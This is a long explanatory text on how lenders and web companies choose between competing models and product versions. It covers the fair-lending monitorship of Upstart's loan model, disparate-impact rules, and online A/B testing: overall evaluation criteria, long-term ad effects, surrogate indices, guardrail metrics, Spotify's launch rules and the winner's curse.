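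Under the OCC's 1997 bulletin, a gap like this broke the law only if the input that caused it lacked a business justification, or if the bank had a substitute available that predicted repayment about as well and did less harm. A champion might therefore beat every challenger the bank tried and still be unlawful, because the bank could have built a fairer model that worked as well but had never looked for one.

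Upstart, an American lending platform, let outsiders conduct such a search. Its machine-learning model used information about applicants' education, and two campaign groups feared this would disadvantage people of colour. In December 2020 Upstart and the groups appointed a law firm, Relman Colfax, as an independent monitor.

Upstart normally decided whether to replace its current model by running it and a new candidate on past loans. It retrained the current model on the same recent data as the candidate, tested both on identical batches of borrowers, and calculated the difference in their errors at least 15 times. If the candidate was significantly more accurate, Upstart would generally adopt it. This comparison took no account of race, which Upstart tested separately.

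In Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), the monitor looked for alternative models whenever a gap in approval rates was statistically significant and the adverse impact ratio was below 0.90. Using estimates of applicants' race, the monitor found that the gap for Black applicants met both conditions in early 2022. Hispanic and female applicants also had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but their ratios were not below 0.90.

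The monitor then tried different settings and combinations of inputs to find models with a smaller gap. It ruled out any that were meaningfully less accurate or that created a significant new gap for another group. FinRegLab's *Summary of Disparate Impact Usability Results* compares several other search methods and finds that automated searches work better than simply removing inputs, though a fairer model may predict less well.

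The monitor and Upstart could not agree on how much accuracy a fairer model may lose. The monitor based its limit on the uncertainty in the baseline's score. The baseline's average error had a standard error of 10 points, so the monitor would accept an alternative whose average error was within 10 points of the baseline's. Upstart preferred to measure the difference between the two models directly.

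The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose an alternative's error is higher than the baseline's by 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 points on five batches of borrowers. The average difference is 9 points, and the standard error is small, at 0.7, because both models scored the same borrowers. Upstart would conclude that the alternative is definitely worse, while the monitor would accept it because the average difference is less than 10 points.

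Upstart's method is better for testing whether one model is less accurate than another. But a real difference can be too small to matter, and the monitor had some evidence of this. It trained a simplified baseline and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same years, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better on two of five batches. However, the monitor had used data from as late as 2021 to decide which inputs to remove, which may have helped the alternative.

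A weakness of the monitor's limit is that it depends on the number of batches. With 15 batches instead of five, the 10-point allowance would have shrunk to about 5, although a point of error would have cost Upstart and its investors just as much. It would make more sense to base the limit on the cost of the lost accuracy. Some lenders do something closer to this, according to the monitor's final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024). If they would not rebuild a model over a 5% fall in performance, they may accept the same fall in exchange for a fairer model.

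Upstart rejected the monitor's limit, arguing that its investors were unusually sensitive to accuracy, but adopted nearly all the other recommendations. The monitor warned that lenders may rarely adopt a fairer model if it must exactly match the baseline. Developers have already tuned the baseline to do as well as possible on the chosen metric, so an alternative that also serves another goal will often score a little lower on that metric.

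### The law on unequal results

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. On 22 April 2026 it published a final rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports. The CFPB now holds, for the first time in the law's nearly 50 years of operation, that the Act does not allow disparate-impact claims, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

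Other agencies have made similar changes. The OCC removed disparate impact from its examiners' handbook, *Fair Lending* (2023), in July 2025. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

Under the new Regulation B, a lender could promote the challenger in the example above even if a fairer, equally profitable model existed. The lender still could not use race, or a close substitute for race, as an input.

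The courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit to overturn the changes, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

Other laws also apply to lenders. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows disparate-impact claims. States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, partly over claims that its AI model for approving loans could disadvantage Black and Hispanic applicants.

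### Whether review is worth the wait

Supporters of independent review point out that developers have a reason to overlook faults in their own models because they want to see them launched. Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools for checking that banks' AI systems operate safely. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes a new set of questions and risk tiers for the state agencies that supervise about 79% of American banks.

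Critics say review costs too much and delays better models. Banks spent heavily on regular validation and documentation under SR 11-7, according to Orrick, and the industry complained that supervisors applied the guidance more rigidly than intended, especially to small banks. Delay can also hurt borrowers. The Chicago Fed's *Recent Fair Lending Developments* cites results Upstart gave the CFPB, in which its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have. If that figure is right, a lender that kept a traditional model during a long review would have rejected many applicants the new model would have accepted.

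In 1997 the OCC warned that a new model could take 12 to 24 months to develop and validate, and told banks to consider the bad loans they would make by using the old model in the meantime.

In the previous section's example, each model approved 6,000 applicants, and 270 of the champion's borrowers defaulted, compared with 210 of the challenger's. If the bank made another 6,000 loans with the champion while it reviewed the challenger, it would have 60 extra defaults, which would cost $60,000 at $1,000 each. If the review has a 5% chance of catching a serious fault, the delay is worthwhile when such a fault would cost more than $1.2 million.

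A large bank could easily lose that much if it used a faulty model on millions of accounts, while a small bank might not, which is a reasonable argument for asking less of small banks. But that sum leaves out the harm to applicants whom a model wrongly refuses, and a bank that considers only its own losses will do too little review.

Review can also add less delay than critics suggest, because reviewers can study the model's design and look for fairer alternatives while the lender waits for the results of a live test, which may take a year or more. Review is harder to fit in when a company replaces its models quickly. Relman Colfax found an alternative that would probably have been good enough for Upstart and fairer to Black applicants, but Upstart had updated its model before the firm finished its analysis.

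## Web companies choose the metric that decides, 2000s to 2020s

Web companies rarely have reviewers who can stop a winning challenger, so it matters more which metric they use to pick the winner. This metric is called the overall evaluation criterion.

### The case for letting tests decide

Experts are bad at predicting which changes will work. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reports that a third of Microsoft's ideas succeed and another third make things worse. A team that launched every idea untested would therefore do harm about as often as good. At Slack, the workplace messaging company, only about 30% of monetization tests succeed, according to *Introduction and Motivation*. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) cites a report that Netflix considers 90% of what it tries to be wrong.

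Experts also overlook good ideas. In 2012 a Microsoft employee suggested lengthening the headlines of ads on Bing by adding the first line of text below them. Managers gave the idea a low priority, and it sat for more than six months until an engineer noticed how little code it needed and started a test. Within hours an alarm went off because the new version was earning too much money, which usually means a bug such as billing advertisers twice. The longer headline had in fact raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significantly hurting the main measures of user experience. At that rate, the delay cost Microsoft at least $50 million.

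Tests also let junior staff overrule senior ones. Greg Linden, an engineer at Amazon, built a prototype that recommended products based on what was in a customer's shopping cart. A senior vice-president of marketing thought it would distract people from paying, and Linden's superiors told him to stop. He ran a test anyway, and the recommendations won by such a wide margin that Amazon hurried to launch them. At Bing, managers favoured a project to show Facebook and Twitter content beside search results. The company spent more than $25 million on it, then gave up after about two years of experiments showed no significant benefit.

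A better score on stored data does not guarantee a business gain either. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019) summarises a paper in which data scientists at Booking.com drew lessons from about 150 customer-facing models. One lesson, according to *#10 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, is that a model's performance is not strongly correlated with business performance. The German shop OTTO found a closer link, but it compared settings of a single model, while Booking.com's models did many different jobs.

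Speed may be part of the explanation, because a score on stored data usually doesn't reflect how long the model takes to answer. When Microsoft deliberately slowed Bing down, each 100 milliseconds of delay reduced revenue by 0.6%. A more accurate ranking model that took 100 milliseconds longer would have to earn over 0.6% more to break even, and only a live test would measure the revenue lost to the delay.

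### The bug that raised revenue by 30%

Kohavi, Deng and colleagues also describe a Bing experiment in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. If Bing had chosen versions by revenue alone, it would have ranked this bug above the longer headline, the best money-making idea in its history.

Revenue rose because people clicked more on the ads, which looked more useful next to bad results. Queries rose because people had to search again when the first attempt failed. Both figures resembled the long-term goals of Bing's executives, which were a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. But a search engine that kept giving bad answers would lose its users to competitors.

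To find a better metric, Bing's analysts split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't help decide a test, because the experimenters fix it when they split the traffic. Sessions per user should rise, since satisfied people come back more often. Queries per session should normally fall, because a good search engine answers a question in fewer attempts. However, a fall can also mean people gave up, so it is an improvement only if they found what they wanted.

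The total can mislead. In a hypothetical case, a bug makes each session longer at first, but people later start to visit less often.

| | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bug | 1,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 20,000 |
| During a short test | 1,000 | 10 | 2.2 | 22,000 |
| After people lose patience | 1,000 | 8 | 2.2 | 17,600 |

The short test shows a 10% gain, but the later result is a 12% loss, even if nobody leaves altogether. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes an experiment in which Microsoft researchers deliberately made Bing's results worse and saw real users behave this way. People first put more effort into rewording their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Three months after another bug had given Bing users a very bad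 experience, they still had not fully returned to their earlier behaviour.

Bing made sessions per user a key part of its criterion and weighed revenue against it. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Kohavi, 2013) describes a test in which Bing added links to each ad. This raised revenue but made the user metrics worse, probably because the ads took up more of the page. The team kept the links and showed fewer ads per search. The new version still earned tens of millions of dollars more a year, without the harm to users.

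Amazon made a similar mistake with pop-up ads, which won their A/B tests because they brought in more revenue at first. The company kept them on the site for months, then took them down when its staff could show that they were hurting customers' long-term happiness, and revenue with it.

A metric can rise even when users' behaviour has not changed. Bing once added code that slightly slowed the page whenever someone clicked on a result, and recorded clicks went up. Some browsers, especially Safari, often dropped the message reporting a click if the user moved to another page too quickly, and the delay gave more of these messages time to arrive. If Bing had judged the test by clicks, it would have chosen the slower page because of a counting error.

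Kohavi and Thomke recommend that companies review their criterion every year. They also advise tracking its component metrics separately, so that a team can see why a version won. Choosing the components takes judgment because there can be many candidates. Bing alone has created more than 6,000 metrics.

### Why the better metric is hard to move

Sessions per user reflects Bing's goals better than revenue or queries do, but few changes affect it enough for a test to detect. Kohavi and Thomke say most changes in user engagement are smaller than 1%.

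The sample-size formula from the first section shows the cost. To work with percentage changes, analysts replace the standard deviation with the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the average:

n = 16 × CV² / (percentage change squared), per arm.

If a metric's coefficient of variation is 1.5, detecting a 1% change takes 16 × 2.25 / 0.0001 = 360,000 users per arm, and detecting a 0.1% change takes 36 million. Bing runs hundreds of experiments at a time, so it can't give each one that many users.

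Running the test for longer adds little precision. The width of the confidence interval is roughly proportional to CV/√n, where CV is the coefficient of variation and n is the number of users. A longer test brings in more users, but for sessions per user the CV grows too, probably because daily users keep adding sessions while new arrivals have only one or two. Suppose a test has 1 million users and a CV of 1.5 after one week, and 2 million users and a CV of 2.1 after four weeks. CV/√n is about 0.0015 both times, so the three extra weeks add almost no precision. In Bing's data the ratio changed by less than 10% over 31 days. The solution is to put more users into the test each day.

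Some changes do have a large enough effect to move sessions per user. Microsoft tested protection against malicious software that inserted extra ads into Bing's pages, with 3.8 million users potentially affected. Sessions per user rose, people found what they wanted more often, and annual revenue grew by several million dollars.

Netflix has the same difficulty with retention, the share of subscribers who stay. Changes to its recommendations have very small effects on retention, so teams usually look at engagement as well. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes combining the two in a weighted average:

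score = a × effect on engagement + (1 − a) × effect on retention.

The weight a depends on the size of the test. In a small test, the retention result is mostly noise, so engagement, the proxy, should count for more. In a very large test, retention should get almost all the weight. With the values in Chou's simulation, the formula gives the proxy about 93% of the weight at 1,000 users per arm and about 11% at 20,000. The weight also depends on how closely the two metrics moved together in past experiments. A company with a poor proxy should therefore run fewer and larger tests, even though this means trying fewer ideas.

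### How Google measured ad blindness

Even a well-chosen metric can favour the wrong version if the test ends before people adapt. People who often see poor ads learn to ignore them, which researchers call ad blindness. People who see useful ads can become more willing to click.

For example, a site shows each visitor 10 ads, people click on 2% of them, and each click earns $1, so a visitor is worth 20 cents. The site now shows 12 ads, and the click rate slips to 1.9% because the extra ads are slightly worse. A visitor is now worth 22.8 cents, a gain of 14%. But if people gradually learn to ignore the ads and the click rate falls to 1.6%, a visitor is worth only 19.2 cents, 4% less than at the start.

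Researchers at Google wanted to measure this learning on its search pages. They couldn't just run a longer A/B test, because the immediate effect of showing more ads is much larger than the effect of learning and varies with the season and other changes to the system. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to separate the effect of learning from the immediate effect.

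In the simpler design, one group sees more ads for several months while another sees the usual number. Google then shows both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups click must come from what they learned earlier. But the researchers find out nothing until the long test is over.

In the other design, Google also picks a new group each day from a large pool of people who otherwise see the usual number of ads. The new group sees the extra ads for only one day, which is too short to learn much. It sees the same version of the page as the long-term group that day, so a difference in their clicks shows how much the long-term group has learned so far.

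Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. People's willingness to click moved quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly along the curve

learning after t days = final learning × (1 − e^(−kt)),

with the same speed k for all ten changes. Effects of this kind can easily escape a short test. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report that on social media a change in ranking takes about a month to reach half its final effect on the number of daily users. If that effect follows the same kind of curve, a two-week test catches only about 28% of it, and a three-month test about 88%.

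One weakness is that Google identified people by cookies, small files that a browser stores, and many people delete them. The studies could therefore have measured something peculiar to people who keep their cookies for months. Hohnhold and colleagues think this unlikely, because ad quality predicted how much people learned, and a fault in the cookies would not produce that pattern. Quality meant both how relevant an ad was and how good a page it led to (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015, *Focus on the Long-Term*).

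These results led Google to change its ad-ranking formula in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad, and later to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Google reports that the cut benefited both users and the business. The team also built a model that predicts learning from ad quality, which added long-term effects to the criterion for ordinary short tests. The model had few data points because each one required a study of about three months, and it was much worse at predicting the effects of changes to the page's design.

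*Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the Google research, concludes that most websites would make more profit in the long term if they showed fewer ads. This claim is broader than the evidence supports, because the effect depends on the site and the ads. An experiment by Sahni and Zhang found that people used a search engine more when its ads were more prominent, perhaps because the ads gave them useful information.

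The music service Pandora tested the effect of ads over an even longer period. From June 2014 to April 2016, it played different numbers of ads to nine groups, each with 1% of its listeners. It interrupted the music three, four or six times an hour and played one ad, two ads or an average of 1.5 each time. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, found that extra ads reduced listening three times as much as a month-long test would have suggested. More ads also led more people to pay for the ad-free version, so Pandora could not determine the best number of ads from the drop in listening alone.

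### Holdout groups

Google and Pandora each studied one kind of change, but a large web company launches hundreds of changes a year, and their combined effect may differ from the sum of the test results. Some changes win their tests partly by chance, so their measured gains are too high. Others may cancel each other out, or annoy users only in combination, as when ten teams each add a notification.

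Bing repeats tests to reduce the effect of luck. It expects the several hundred people who work on search relevance to raise one metric by a combined 2% a year. When a change wins, the team tests it again and counts only the gain in the second test towards the target. This removes much of the exaggeration in the measured gains, but it doesn't account for the effects that changes have on each other.

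A holdout group measures the joint effect directly. The company keeps the old version for some randomly chosen users while everyone else gets each new launch. *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* explains that platforms such as Facebook use these groups to measure the cumulative effect of many experiments. Collis and colleagues used one at Facebook to study the effects of advertising over nine years, far longer than any normal test.

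If 20 winning changes each raised activity by 0.2% in a year's tests, the company might expect users of the new version to be about 4% more active than the holdout group. If the difference is only 1%, at least some of the changes did less after launch than their tests suggested. But the comparison does not show which ones, because the two groups differ in all 20 changes.

Holdout groups also require engineers to keep an old version working, and the people in the group miss out on improvements. Companies therefore tend to use them for their most important changes. The method is easiest to apply to a single feature. Sigerson and colleagues describe how Facebook sent some users only its most relevant notifications. The time they spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group. Facebook would probably have judged the change a failure after an ordinary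 test.

### Predicting the long-term result

Companies can rarely wait a year, so many try to predict the long-term result from a short test. A surrogate index combines several early measurements into a forecast of the later outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one from an experiment, which shows how the new version changes the early measurements, and older non-experimental records, which show how those measurements relate to the long-term outcome.

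Take a film subscription service that wants to know how a new recommendation model will affect retention after a year. In its old records, each extra day of use in the first two weeks goes with a retention rate 2 percentage points higher, and each film watched to the end adds half a point. In a two-week test, the challenger raises days of use by 0.15 per person but lowers the number of films finished by 0.2. The index is

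(2 × 0.15) + (0.5 × −0.2) = 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2,

so the forecast is a gain of 0.2 points.

The forecast is correct only if the challenger affects retention entirely through the measurements in the index, an assumption statisticians call surrogacy. More precisely, once analysts know a person's early measurements and background, knowing which version that person got must not help them predict the later outcome. A second assumption, comparability, is that early behaviour predicts the later outcome the same way in the old records as in the new experiment.

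Surrogacy fails if the challenger affects retention by another route. Perhaps the new model recommends long drama series, and many people cancel when they finish one. They watch more in the first two weeks and leave in the fourth month. If these cancellations lower retention by 0.8 points, the net effect is a loss of 0.6 points, although the index predicts a gain. Athey and colleagues give the example of smaller classes, which may raise pupils' later earnings through social skills that test scores do not fully capture. An index built only from test scores would miss part of the benefit.

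Nobody can check from the two sets of data whether the new version has an effect of its own, because the experiment does not include the long-term outcome and the old records do not include the new version. Adding more early measurements to the index makes surrogacy more plausible, because the index then covers more of the possible routes, but it does not help with a route that has no visible effect until after the test.

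The weights in the index can also be wrong, because keen viewers tend to stay anyway, as heavy users of Office 365 do. Pandora's ordinary records were misleading in this way. Standard statistical methods applied to them suggested that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, but the experiment showed an increase.

The forecast sometimes has the wrong sign, a problem that *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls the surrogate paradox. For example, a challenger might make 900 casual users watch 10 minutes more a day without affecting whether they stay, while 100 devoted users watch 20 minutes less and 10 of them cancel. Average viewing would rise by 7 minutes, but retention would fall by a percentage point. *PROXIMA* (2026) gives a method for scoring a metric's reliability and finding groups of users for whom it fails.

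Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme in California that had followed people for nine years. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and tried to predict them using records from three others. Six quarters of data on jobs, earnings and welfare payments gave an estimate close to the nine-year effect. For average employment, the estimate's standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct measurement. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) used data from the same programme. Even after 32 quarters, assuming that the average effect so far would continue gave an estimate outside the margin of error of the true effect. An index came closer, and improved as it included more quarters and more kinds of measurement.

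The evidence from subscription businesses is less clear. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index to decide who should get price discounts, assuming that discounts affect retention only through early behaviour such as reading and spending. Sigerson and colleagues note that the index gave results similar to those from the real long-term outcomes, but that the comparison had too little statistical power to confirm this.

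### How often short tests mislead

The largest published check comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covers tests of recommendation methods with 1,098 new versions in total. It compares decisions based on a simple index, built from the first 14 days of a metric, with decisions based on the same metric averaged over 63 days. They agreed about 95% of the time, and no version chosen using the index proved significantly harmful at 63 days.

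The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the results at 63 days were not significant, and a rule that declared every version a draw would have agreed 79% of the time. The winners are more informative. Of the versions that a team using the index would have launched, 79% also won at 63 days. But the team would have launched only 65% of the versions that won at 63 days.

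Zhang and colleagues argue that shorter tests are worthwhile even if they miss a third of the winners. To find as many winners as before, Netflix would have to run about 53% more tests (1/0.65 ≈ 1.53). Cutting each test from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many. The benefit depends on Netflix having enough good ideas to test and on extra tests costing very little.

Agreement was also easier to achieve in this study than it would be in a true long-term forecast. The 63-day average includes the 14 days that went into the index, so more than a fifth of the period had already been observed. And two months is short for a subscription that people may keep for years. The results are good evidence that Netflix can save seven weeks on a routine test, but much weaker evidence about what happens after a year.

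Sigerson and colleagues brought together 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities to compare their experience. Most thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and harm in the long run, or the other way round. Microsoft's researchers had reached a similar view in 2012, after finding no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction because users got used to a change. The experts also found that complicated forecasts seldom predicted the long-term value of a metric, such as daily visits in six months, better than its early value, such as daily visits in the first week.

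They named three kinds of change for which the direction is more likely to reverse. The first is a change to how a system judges the quality or relevance of content, as in Bing's deliberately worse results and some experiments on social feeds. The second is a change that gets more money from a game's players, who then leave. The third is a change in prices.

The experts' view rests on limited evidence, as Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge. Companies run few long experiments and publish fewer. They also stop tests early when the results look terrible, so they seldom learn whether those results would have improved. Facebook would not have discovered the benefit of sending fewer notifications if it had stopped its test early.

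Reversals can also be rare among all tests but common among winners, because a company launches only the versions that do well at first. In the first section's example, 80 of 1,000 challengers were real improvements, and the tests produced 87 wins. If 10 of the other 920 raised the metric sharply for a few weeks and did harm later, as the Bing bug did, all 10 would probably win because their early effects would be so large. They would then make up about a tenth of the wins but only 1% of the challengers.

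Goodhart's law applies to these early measurements too. In one expert's example, a company finds from past experiments that people active on day 7 are more likely to be active on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days. More people would open the app on day 7, but that would no longer be a sign that they liked it enough to stay.

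## Guardrail metrics and written launch rules, 2017 to 2026

Even a well-chosen overall evaluation criterion leaves out things a company does not want to damage. A new recommendation model might raise viewing time but make the app crash more often. Companies therefore add guardrail metrics, which a launch need not improve but must not harm beyond a set limit. Many also write down in advance which combinations of results allow a challenger to launch.

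### What each metric is for

Most teams at Microsoft calculate hundreds of metrics for each test but base the decision on only a handful. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Dirty Dozen*, sort the metrics by purpose:

- Data quality metrics check that the test itself worked. If a team splits its traffic evenly but finds 10% more users in one arm, something has gone wrong with the assignment or the recording, and the other results mean little.
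- The overall evaluation criterion measures whether the new version succeeded.
- Guardrail metrics, such as the time a page takes to load, measure damage elsewhere. Almost any new feature slows a page slightly, so Microsoft tolerates small losses but generally not large ones.
- Local and diagnostic metrics, such as clicks on one part of a page, help to explain why the criterion moved.

Analysts check data quality first because a guardrail metric can give a false alarm. When Microsoft's news site MSN tried opening links in a new browser tab, its homepage appeared to load 8.3% more slowly. In the old version, users returned to the homepage with the back button, and their browsers could reload it quickly from memory. In the new version, the homepage stayed open in its own tab, so these fast reloads disappeared from the average. The new version also had 7.8% fewer homepage loads, a sign that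 the two averages covered different kinds of visit.

InfoQ (2021) reports that Airbnb built a guardrail system to catch launches that improve one team's metrics at the expense of other teams. The system checks whether a metric has fallen past a set threshold, whether the test had enough power, and whether any fall is statistically significant.

### Proof of harm or proof of safety

Schultzberg's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, an article from the music service Spotify, describes two ways to test a guardrail. With an inferiority test, a company launches unless it finds proof of harm. With a non-inferiority test, it launches only if it finds proof that any harm is smaller than a margin it chose beforehand.

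Suppose an online grocer adds an express checkout so that more people will complete a purchase. It worries that they will buy less each time, so it makes the average purchase a guardrail with a margin of 1%. After a test on 100,000 customers, the estimated change is −0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.3% to +0.5%. The grocer would launch under an inferiority test, because the interval includes zero and so doesn't show harm. It would not launch under a non-inferiority test, because the interval also includes losses of more than 1%, which that test must rule out.

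If the estimate stays the same as the test grows, the two decisions eventually swap:

| Customers in the test | 95% confidence interval | Inferiority test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −1.3% to +0.5% | Launch | Block |
| 400,000 | −0.85% to +0.05% | Launch | Launch |
| 1,600,000 | −0.63% to −0.18% | Block | Launch |

With 1.6 million customers, the grocer knows that the new checkout reduces the average purchase and that the loss is within the limit it agreed to accept.

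The inferiority test has a weakness: less precise data make a launch easier to justify. In one MSN test, page views per user rose by a statistically insignificant 0.5%, with a confidence interval of about 5% either side. The test could reliably detect only changes of 7.8% or more, so the tested change could have reduced page views by several percent without being flagged.

Non-inferiority tests avoid this problem but can need far more users, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. If a team wants to detect a 1% gain on its main metric and allows a 0.2% loss on an equally variable guardrail, the guardrail requires 25 times as many users. *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports that teams frequently give up on non-inferiority tests for this reason and go back to checking whether the interval contains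 zero. At Spotify, by contrast, teams usually start with inferiority tests, and Schultzberg says almost all of them use non-inferiority tests within a year. Different margins may explain the contrast, since a looser margin requires fewer users.

Schultzberg argues that choosing the margin is also useful in itself, because a team has to decide how much of one metric it would give up to improve another.

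Alcain and colleagues propose a compromise for changes that are not meant to improve anything for users, such as moving to new servers. They calculate an expected loss:

expected loss = chance of harm × average size of the harm if there is any.

If the estimated effect is exactly zero, the expected loss is about 0.4 times the standard error. The expected loss is therefore 0.1% for a test with an interval of ±0.5% and 1% for a test with an interval of ±5%. The second launch is ten times as risky, even though both intervals contain zero. A company can set a limit on the expected loss and weigh it against the savings from the new servers.

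The evidence for this method is thin. Alcain and colleagues applied it to 17 past decisions at Meta, in which experts had launched 14 changes and blocked three. A limit of 1% reproduced all 17 decisions, but when the researchers tested each case with a limit set using only the other 16, the method caught only two of the three blocked changes. A simpler rule, which blocked anything with more than an 80% chance of harm, did equally well. Matching the experts' decisions also doesn't show that those decisions were right.

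### Spotify's launch rule

A company with several metrics also has to decide how to combine them. Under the rule in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Spotify recommends a launch only if all of these conditions hold:

- At least one success metric, meaning a metric the team set out to improve, is significantly better.
- Every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test.
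- No success metric, guardrail or other monitored metric is significantly worse.
- No quality check shows that the test was faulty.

For example, a team trying to increase music listening might use podcast listening as a guardrail, in case people switch from podcasts to music, and also monitor the share of users whose app crashes. The third condition makes the rule stricter than a non-inferiority test alone. The grocer's test on 1.6 million customers would pass the second condition but fail the third, because the loss is small but certain.

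Analysts usually require stronger evidence from each test when they run many at once. If a useless challenger has ten independent success metrics, each with a 5% chance of looking better by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Spotify therefore divides the 5% by the number of success metrics. With ten, each has to pass at the 0.5% level, which keeps the chance of any false success to 5% at most.

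Guardrails need no such correction. Suppose a challenger cuts podcast listening by exactly the margin. The podcast test wrongly passes it 5% of the time, but to launch, the challenger must also pass every other guardrail. The chance of passing them all can't be greater than the chance of passing any one of them:

P(pass every guardrail) ≤ P(pass the podcast guardrail) ≤ 5%.

Adding guardrails can only make a harmful launch less likely.

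But each added guardrail also raises the chance of blocking a good launch. If each test has 80% power, a harmless challenger has an 80% chance of passing each guardrail. Its chance of passing them all is 0.8⁵ = 33% with five independent guardrails and 0.8¹⁰ = 11% with ten. Real metrics tend to be correlated, which makes the problem less severe. If all ten were perfectly correlated, the chance would be 80%.

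Spotify solves this by designing each test for higher power. A good challenger has to pass G guardrails and improve a success metric, so it can fail in G + 1 ways. If the company accepts a 20% risk of missing a good challenger, it allows each test a risk of 20%/(G + 1). The total risk then cannot exceed 20%, however the metrics are related. With ten guardrails, each test is allowed a 1.8% risk and so needs 98.2% power, which takes a little more than twice as many users as 80% power.

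The third and fourth conditions can also block a good launch by chance. Spotify limits this risk by setting a small total false-alarm rate, often 1%, and dividing it among all the tests for these conditions. At that level, the tests have a negligible effect on power.

Spotify treats a test with no clear winner or loser as informative only if every metric had enough power, and it has trouble meeting this standard. Its *Beyond Winning* reports that most of the tests that fall short have enough power for several metrics but not for all of them.

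### What Spotify's rollbacks count

Spotify runs more than 10,000 experiments a year and rolls back 42% of them after guardrails detect a change for the worse, according to its *What is a Product Experimentation?*. That would be about 4,200 rollbacks a year.

The true number may be lower. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, opens with the same description but later says that the 42% "either didn't improve the target metric or degraded something else that mattered". By that definition, the 42% includes some changes that brought no benefit but did no harm.

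*Beyond Winning* reports that in the two divisions that run about 80% of Spotify's experiments, about 12% of tests find a winner. About 64% produce a result the company can act on, which may be a win, a regression or reliable evidence of no effect, so the last two make up about 52% of tests. If regressions accounted for 42%, only 10% would be left for reliable evidence of no effect. That is possible, but the 42% figure may not cover the same tests as the others.

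Spotify also calculates these win and learning rates per test rather than per idea, so a test that a team restarts after fixing a bug is counted again. Many of the changes, such as system updates, were not meant to improve anything for users and so could not have won. Spotify also sells its testing software, Confidence, and has not published how many of the regressions were false alarms.

Still, the low win rate supports Rydberg's main argument that after years of tuning, a product is hard to improve but as easy as ever to break. Rydberg adds that AI coding tools let teams build more features without making their ideas any better. If half of all features make the product worse, a team that goes from 10 features a quarter to 40 will produce 20 harmful ones instead of 5.

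When the main metric improves but a guardrail gets worse, Rydberg wants the team to investigate how large the loss is, whether it lasts, and whether the guardrail matters to users, rather than always deciding by the guardrail alone.

### Why winners look better than they are

A launch rule limits how often a company makes the wrong decision, but it does not make a winner's measured gain accurate. Some versions win partly by luck, so winners' measured gains are too high on average, an error statisticians call the winner's curse.

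Bing once ran an experiment that showed a statistically significant improvement in one of its most important metrics, a measure of user satisfaction that few experiments change. The p-value was 0.029, which means a difference at least this large would appear about 3% of the time if the change had no effect. The team repeated the test with twice the traffic and found no significant change.

Companies can't afford to repeat every test, so some correct the estimates instead. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, start from a standard formula that pulls each result towards zero:

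corrected effect = measured effect × V / (V + s²).

V is the variance of the true effects, which analysts estimate from past experiments, and s is the standard error of the new test. If most past changes did very little, V is small, so a large measured gain is probably luck. A very precise new test has a small s, so the correction has little effect.

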